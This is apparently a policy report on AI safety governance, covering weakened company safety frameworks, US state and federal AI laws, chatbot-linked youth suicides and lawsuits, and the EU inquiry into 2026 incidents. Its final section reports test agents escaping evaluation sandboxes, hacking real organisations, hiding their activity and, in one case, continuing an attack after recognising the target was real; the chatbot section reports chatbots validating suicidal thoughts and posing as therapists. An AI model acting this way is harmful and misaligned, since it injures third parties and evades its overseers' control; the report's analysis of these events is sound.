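Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the companies did any of this because of the commitments or would have done it anyway. Andrew Ivy's claim at Nuremberg that American researchers already followed the rules raised the same difficulty.

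The best evidence on the Seoul promises concerns the frameworks themselves. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, used 65 criteria to compare the twelve frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and many left important decisions open with phrases such as "may consider".

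Even by the standards of nuclear power, which are harsh for a young industry, a company that copied the best existing provision on each point from its competitors would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. SaferAI had an interest in one of the results because it had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

Even a good safety framework can go unapplied. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing test results, although it had promised in its draft framework to share them. The draft also set limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded those limits in tests of hacking skill. xAI left the limits out of the final version, which it published in August.

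### The retreat from pausing

Other companies have also weakened their frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Anthropic came first with a C+. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework two years after Seoul.

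The institute is a campaigning organisation, which is a reason to be careful with its grades. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index came out that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But anyone can check the institute's claim about the pause pledges by comparing the old and new frameworks.

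In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the University of Oxford, systematically followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. The companies weakened, removed or relocated 75 percent of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance. They also added 173 new ones, so weakenings, removals and relocations made up just under half of all the changes.

When the companies published an account of a revision, they did not clearly announce 64 percent of the changes, including 70 percent of those that weakened a pledge and 52 percent of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as AI speeding up research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates", which nobody can measure precisely, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

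Zhu relied on Anthropic's Claude models to code the commitments, and no second person independently checked the coding. Different models agreed well on which commitments had weakened but less well on whether a company had announced the change. The finding that companies mostly weakened existing commitments is therefore more reliable than the estimated share of changes they did not announce.

The companies have a serious argument for making a pause conditional. A developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival and leave the world no safer. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support a pause if other leading developers, including Chinese ones, stopped on the same terms and everyone could verify it. But the Seoul promise had no such condition, even though the companies already had rivals when they made it. If companies will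 keep a promise only when their competitors do the same, someone with authority over all of them has to hold them to it, which is a good argument for legislation.

### Three state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). He signed a milder one, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer counts as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

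New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's. The compromise adopted much of California's wording but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* lists the original bill's maximums as $10 million and $30 million.

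| Matter | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Company writes, publishes and must follow its own | The same |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Reporting an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary every three months |
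| Outside assessment | Company must describe how it uses outsiders | The same |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who receives reports | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the New York office can write further rules, including on what companies must publish, so the state could tighten its law without going back to the legislature.

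Neither law directly requires an independent audit. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

SB 53 made voluntary safety frameworks binding 29 months after the first White House commitments. American law took 27 years after the Nuremberg judgment to require consent across federally funded research. The comparison makes the AI laws look somewhat better than they are, because each company still decides what its framework says. The surgeon general's 1966 order also let universities choose their own principles, but it required a committee to consider three specified matters before any study could begin.

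A developer in California can therefore comply by lowering its standards. It has to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval. Zhu found that 60 percent of changes were unannounced in revisions made before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and 67 percent in those made after, though there were too few revisions to tell whether the law made any difference.

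A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any developer that counts as large, so it is a far weaker threat than the loss of federal grants was to universities. The ban on misleading statements about safety may matter more, because an accusation of lying from a state attorney general could damage a company's reputation with customers and investors. It is too early to judge how firmly the states will enforce these laws, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the other two have not yet taken effect.

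The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A company may therefore not have to report a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from.

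The public will not see the incident reports either, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish only an annual summary that does not identify the companies. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report could show criminals how to repeat an attack. But officials did not stop the Tuskegee study until a journalist reported it. California's protection for employees who report dangers is a useful safeguard against a repetition, and Peter Buxtun had no such protection when he complained about the study.

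### Did a scandal come first?

No single scandal preceded California's law, SB 53. The legislature lists its reasons in the opening section, and none is an incident. It cites "concern" that advanced AI "could have" catastrophic capabilities, a report commissioned by the governor, and testimony about how quickly the models were improving. It also says that major developers had already made it an industry practice to publish frameworks, but that not all of them reported enough. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

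New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and it was also trying to prevent disasters that had not happened. State laws on companion chatbots, by contrast, followed the deaths of young users.

Illinois passed SB 315 after a more alarming half-year. In early 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and in June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend a successor, Fable 5, within days of its release. These events may have helped the bill pass. But Anthropic had announced Mythos's abilities itself, so the case was unlike the exposure of the Tuskegee study.

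The state laws therefore count against the prediction that AI safety rules will not be adopted until there is a scandal. They may still support a weaker prediction, that strict rules will not be adopted without one, since the rules that passed were mild. Newsom vetoed the strict bill and Hochul had the fines reduced. The World Medical Association had likewise endorsed consent in 1964 without a scandal, by relaxing the requirement where doctors objected most. But a scandal might not have saved the stricter AI bills, since Congress rejected the strongest proposals for controlling research even after the Tuskegee study had made the front pages.

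### The White House Accord

The federal government has returned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the AI task force.

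The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed dates for four of its main goals at a meeting covered in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. By 31 December each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that reviews by company boards are also due in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report calling the agreement "nonbinding", and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

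This is more precise than the promises of 2023. On 1 January, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas Wang and colleagues had to invent criteria for whether a company had "empowered" its safety staff. The Accord also gives an outsider the job of checking the company, which the first White House commitments did not do.

The companies will hire these auditors themselves, however, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The reviewers who decided in 1969 to leave the Tuskegee men untreated were also outside experts, chosen by the agency that ran the study. An audit would be much more useful if the auditor had to report serious problems to the government and the company could not easily dismiss an auditor who did.

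### Companies as authors of the rules

AI companies have also tried to influence binding law. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent, and the people evaluating models would not have needed a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

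In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published stricter proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In December the news site Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is meant to control.

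Sacks's charge fits the leaked bill better than it fits Amodei's plan. A developer gains much more from a law that removes stricter state rules and makes it hard for the government to act than from one that lets officials stop its training runs. Still, expensive requirements can protect a rich company from smaller competitors, so Sacks's suspicion is not absurd, and much would depend on which companies the rules covered. California and New York dealt with this problem by placing most duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million.

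Legislators have good reason to consult AI companies, which know their models better than legislators do. But the history of research ethics suggests caution about letting the companies decide how much outside control to accept. In 1973, officials at the National Institutes of Health, who knew medical research very well, used their influence to defeat a proposal for a regulator with power over them.

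Industry also had some influence on SB 53, even though advocacy groups sponsored it. The leading developers had invented safety frameworks, and the legislature required other large developers to adopt the practice. The law could pass partly because it required little of the leaders that they had not already promised. Relying on companies' own promises also weakens the law, because companies have been loosening the frameworks it enforces.

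### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable law. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act to require independent audits and set uniform national standards that would avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

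Senators were then discussing a "kill switch" for AI, a ban on superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their bill.

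By early December there were three main proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | The least prescriptive |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
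| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside the companies |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Five months earlier, one stated purpose of the FRONTIER Act had been to replace the states' different rules with uniform national ones.

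The bills would give the new regulator the power to stop dangerous work, as Hubert Humphrey's failed bill would have done for medical research. The AI bills may have a better chance of passing because the government already acts in some ways as if it had this power. It used export controls to suspend Fable 5, and Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Without a statute, officials can abandon that approach at any time.

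## Chatbots and the deaths of young users

Companion chatbots are programs that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Unlike frontier models, they became a political issue only after children had died. The families' lawsuits drew wide attention to the deaths, and California and New York passed laws on these chatbots within a year of the first American suit.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

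In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man who had confided for weeks in a chatbot on the app Chai. The first children whose families blamed a chatbot for their deaths used Character.AI, an app on which people create characters and talk to them. Juliana Peralta, 13, of Colorado, died in November 2023. Sewell Setzer III, 14, of Florida, died in February 2024, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*.

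Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. She told the Senate that it was the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company over a suicide (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). Juliana's family did not sue until September 2025.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. He had been using ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, at first for homework. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, claiming wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

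ABC 17 News reported that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others, from New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not publish the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The settlement ended the Garcia case before any jury considered whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

The cases against OpenAI are still growing in number. A California court has combined many of the private suits into one proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued the company in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and the public that its products were safe when they were not.

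### What the families allege and the companies answer

Garcia says Character.AI designed its chatbots to seem human and to keep children talking. The chatbot her son used took part in sexual role-play and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She says the app had no way to alert an adult when he wrote about suicide, although the company marketed it as safe for children 12 and over.

Character.AI replied that the First Amendment barred her claims because they would punish expression and violate its users' right to receive it. Google said it had played no part in the death. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead. According to the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", so the question remains open. The free-speech defence is stronger against a complaint about particular replies than against one about the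 company's failure to check ages or respond to a child in danger.

Adam's father says in *Written Testimony* (Raine, 2025) that ChatGPT encouraged his son to keep his feelings from his family and validated his suicidal thoughts over several months. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused his death (Insurance Journal, 2025).

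The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Adam's parents accept that ChatGPT offered crisis resources, but say it then continued the harmful conversation. OpenAI's argument about cause is serious, since suicide rarely has a single cause and some users of any very popular product will die by suicide whatever the product does. But Adam's history of suicidal thoughts was also a reason for the chatbot to be more careful with him. OpenAI submitted the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot judge whether the excerpts his parents quote are representative.

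### Existing safeguards and internal knowledge

OpenAI already had a rule for such conversations. On the day the Raines sued, it published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which described safeguards dating back to early 2023. It had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and direct people to help. The company also acknowledged that the safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). The model often followed the rule, but it was least dependable for the people who relied on ChatGPT most, since a lonely or distressed user may talk to a chatbot for months.

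On the day Garcia sued, eight months after Sewell died, Character.AI publicised a pop-up message directing users to a crisis line and promised further protections for minors.

In the strongest allegation about internal knowledge, Raine says that OpenAI's own systems flagged Adam's messages for self-harm but that the company told neither his parents nor the authorities. If the company's records confirm this, OpenAI could detect the danger but had no effective procedure for acting on it. Privacy, false alarms and the risk that some young people would stop confiding in anyone are reasons to be careful about alerting others, but they do not justify having no plan for the most urgent cases.

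Raine also told the Senate that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into a week to beat Google to market. The family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. This comparison is less damning than it sounds, because ending a conversation, unlike refusing to reproduce a song, may leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to.

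Garcia's evidence about Character.AI is more circumstantial. She quotes one of its founders, Noam Shazeer, as wanting to launch quickly and "let people use it however they want". That shows he was in a hurry, but not that he knew of a danger to children. State attorneys general later went further, telling a court that the company had marketed the app as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Garcia could not read her son's last messages because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

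### Hearings and new laws

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Google and Meta, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. Days later, on 16 September, Garcia and Raine testified before Congress. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) calls the hearing Congress's first major one on chatbot safety. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers.

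The states acted sooner. New York put rules on companion chatbots into its budget in May 2025. Operators must refer users to crisis services if they show signs of suicidal thoughts, and must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. The rules took effect that November.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and take steps to limit sexually explicit content for minors, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* notes. They must also publish the protocol and, when they know a user is a minor, suggest a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, so families can enforce the law themselves, which they cannot do under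 California's law on frontier developers.

Garcia campaigned for SB 243, and its sponsor introduced it three months after she sued, so her case very probably helped it pass. But on the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. He feared that it would amount to a ban on minors using such products. Even with named victims and grieving parents at the hearings, California adopted only the milder bill.

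### What the companies changed

Sixteen days after the veto, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company as calling these "extraordinary steps" and in many respects "more conservative than our peers". SB 243 did not require them. Character.AI was facing lawsuits from several families, as well as scrutiny from regulators, and the threat of damages explains its decision to go so far better than the new law does.

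OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers and introduced parental controls at the end of September 2025. In October it updated its default model after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. Another update in May 2026 was meant to help the model recognise risks that emerge gradually, a problem the company had acknowledged in August 2025.

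The time from a death to each response, counted in calendar months, was short by the standards of medical research:

| Response | After Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | After Adam Raine's death, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Family sues | 8 months | 4 months |
| First state law passed (New York) | 15 months | 1 month |
| Senate hearing | 19 months | 5 months |
| California law signed | 20 months | 6 months |
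| California law in force | 23 months | 9 months |
| Main change for minors by the company concerned | 21 months (end of open-ended chat) | 5 months (parental controls) |

The intervals in the last column are partly misleading, because the state bills were already under way when Adam died. The fairest comparison with the Tuskegee study is the time from disclosure to law. Congress passed the National Research Act two years after newspapers exposed the study, and California passed SB 243 one year after Garcia's suit. The cases differ much more in how long the harm stayed out of public view, which was eight months in Sewell's case and forty years in the Tuskegee study.

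The families could act quickly because, unlike the men in Macon County, they had evidence. Adam's parents found months of conversations on his phone. Lawyers and state officials also had experience suing social media companies. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the states' complaints against OpenAI closely resemble earlier ones against Meta.

### Are the new rules working?

There is little independent evidence that companies are following the new rules. Most of the available figures come from the companies themselves, and operators do not have to send California their first annual reports on crisis referrals until July 2027. In OpenAI's tests of its October 2025 update, the share of suicide-related responses that met its standard rose from 77 to 91 percent, according to The Decoder. That is a substantial improvement, but almost one in ten responses still fell short, and a single bad answer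 about suicide can matter.

Outside checks have been less reassuring. Raine (2025), answering senators in *Questions for the Record*, cites a *Washington Post* columnist who took only minutes to get round ChatGPT's new parental controls days after their release. Companies could make such checks easier, since Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, warns that platforms' terms of service create legal uncertainty for independent safety testing. Common Sense Media is a non-profit that rates products for children, so it has first-hand experience of the problem.

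The latest lawsuits are harder to interpret. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 say some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent, and that month Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, filed a new suit over the death of a 15-year-old. No court has yet tested these accusations. A suit filed in 2026 may also concern conversations from before the safeguards improved.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

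Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs first, then "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The lawsuits therefore contributed to the company's failure but were not its only cause.

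Character.AI planned to auction its platform along with users' conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters presented as therapists. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale also included users' IP addresses and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it had flagged. In its privacy policy, the company had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

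In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to stop the sale. The buyer would have had no duty to honour requests to delete data (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. The company later disclosed that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the bid. The opening deal was worth $10 million and put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

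Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, but that it would not transfer any accounts or data of users under 18.

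Excluding minors is a real concession, and the timing suggests that the attorneys general helped to win it. But it may not protect children who gave a false age when they signed up, and it does not protect adults who relied on the old privacy policy when they confided in a chatbot. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that state regulators are still objecting. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and could make the buyer's promise to maintain privacy standards a binding condition.

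## AI agents that got out of their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI model that can use software tools and work through a task with little supervision. The break-ins are the clearest warning shots so far, because they alarmed governments but injured nobody.

Both companies were running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computers. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. To see everything the model can do, they switch off some of its usual safeguards, so the tests are safe only if the agents can't reach real systems.

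### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while looking for material that would help them complete their test. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never meant to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Some tried to conceal their behaviour, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026).

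OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut the service down, closed the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

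OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. The June decision is the hardest to defend because staff had already worked out that the test was causing the activity.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an attack. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. An alert on 19 July about OpenAI's own systems led its investigators to connect those systems to the attack. They told Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. OpenAI disclosed the connection quickly, but it had little choice, because the attack was already public and Hugging Face's investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

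### Anthropic's review of its own tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement prompted the company to review its own records. Staff began the review on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day they had found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

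The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environments, the machines were in fact online. The three models involved behaved differently when they came across signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In all four test runs concerned, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued the attack.
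- Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the test set-up was more at fault than the models. This is a reasonable description of much of what happened, since an agent told to attack a simulated company had some reason to treat its targets as simulated. But it doesn't adequately describe what Opus 4.7 did after recognising that its target was real.

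Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might not have looked for them, and the victims might never have found out. According to Axios, Meta also disclosed in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing, so the problem was not limited to one careless company.

| Event | OpenAI | Anthropic |
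|---|---|---|
| Agents break into outside systems | 11 to 13 July (Hugging Face) | From April |
| Company realises its agents were responsible | 20 July | 24 July |
| Company contacts the victims | 20 July | 27 July |
| Company tells the public | 21 July | 30 July |

Both companies published within a week of realising what had happened. Anthropic's longest delay came before it realised, and the company accepts that it and Irregular could have read the test records more thoroughly. A rule requiring companies to report incidents would not have helped in April, because nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to report. In the Tuskegee study, by contrast, the doctors always knew what they were doing to the men.

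### What the companies changed

OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July and cut off most of its research systems' access to the internet. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model, and it moved the model's weights into restricted storage. It also promised stronger barriers around its research systems, closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning, changes to how it trains them, and a more centralised process for handling incidents. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined the agents' behaviour independently.

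OpenAI's decision to shut down the model was a serious step, especially as several developers had recently weakened their pledges to pause. But OpenAI had never planned to sell the model, so it gave up much less than it would have by withdrawing a commercial product.

Anthropic said it would monitor its test records continuously, check its suppliers more rigorously and do more training to prevent the kind of behaviour Mythos 5 had shown. It also asked METR for an outside review. According to SecurityWeek, while gathering material for METR in August, before METR had reported anything, Anthropic found a batch of records that its own review had missed. The batch included a fourth incident, involving the older model Opus 4.6. Anthropic says further analysis found no other cases as serious.

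Outside bodies also test these models, so better precautions at the companies will not be enough. OpenAI says Britain's AI Security Institute told it on 3 August about 19 events in which models had exceeded the limits of a cybersecurity test. The test had begun on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. Two of the events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. This test ran in controlled imitations of real networks, and its instructions named several systems as off limits.

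### The rules in force at the time

No rule clearly required either company to tell the public. Both had promised in the 2023 White House commitments to share information about risks with governments and each other, but the promise had no deadline and did not define an incident. California's requirement to report critical safety incidents probably did not apply, because the law defines them narrowly.

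The European Union's AI Act was more demanding. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the models' risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. But the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The theft of credentials and code might count as harm to property, but this is far from obvious.

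Older laws may also apply. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit in which a legal non-profit accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law at Hugging Face. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. On 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### The European Commission's powers and questions

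The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models were binding for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, days after the two announcements. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a company just for refusing to answer questions or giving misleading answers. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

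The maximum fine is at least fifteen times California's limit of $1 million per violation, and it is far higher for the largest developers. The power to keep a model off the European market is more like the American government's power to withhold research grants from universities. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for employees of AI companies to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

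Officials were already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before the powers began, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By early September the Commission had sent formal requests for information to some leading developers, which it did not name, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission says it held a special meeting of its panel of independent scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss models escaping control. The advisers were concerned that many incidents may go unreported.

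On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of the inquiry. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's questions cover security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the questions also cover outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

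Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

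### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The companies' best defence is a sentence in Article 2(8) of the Act. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes it as exempting "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The break-ins happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not cover testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that a company had put into service.

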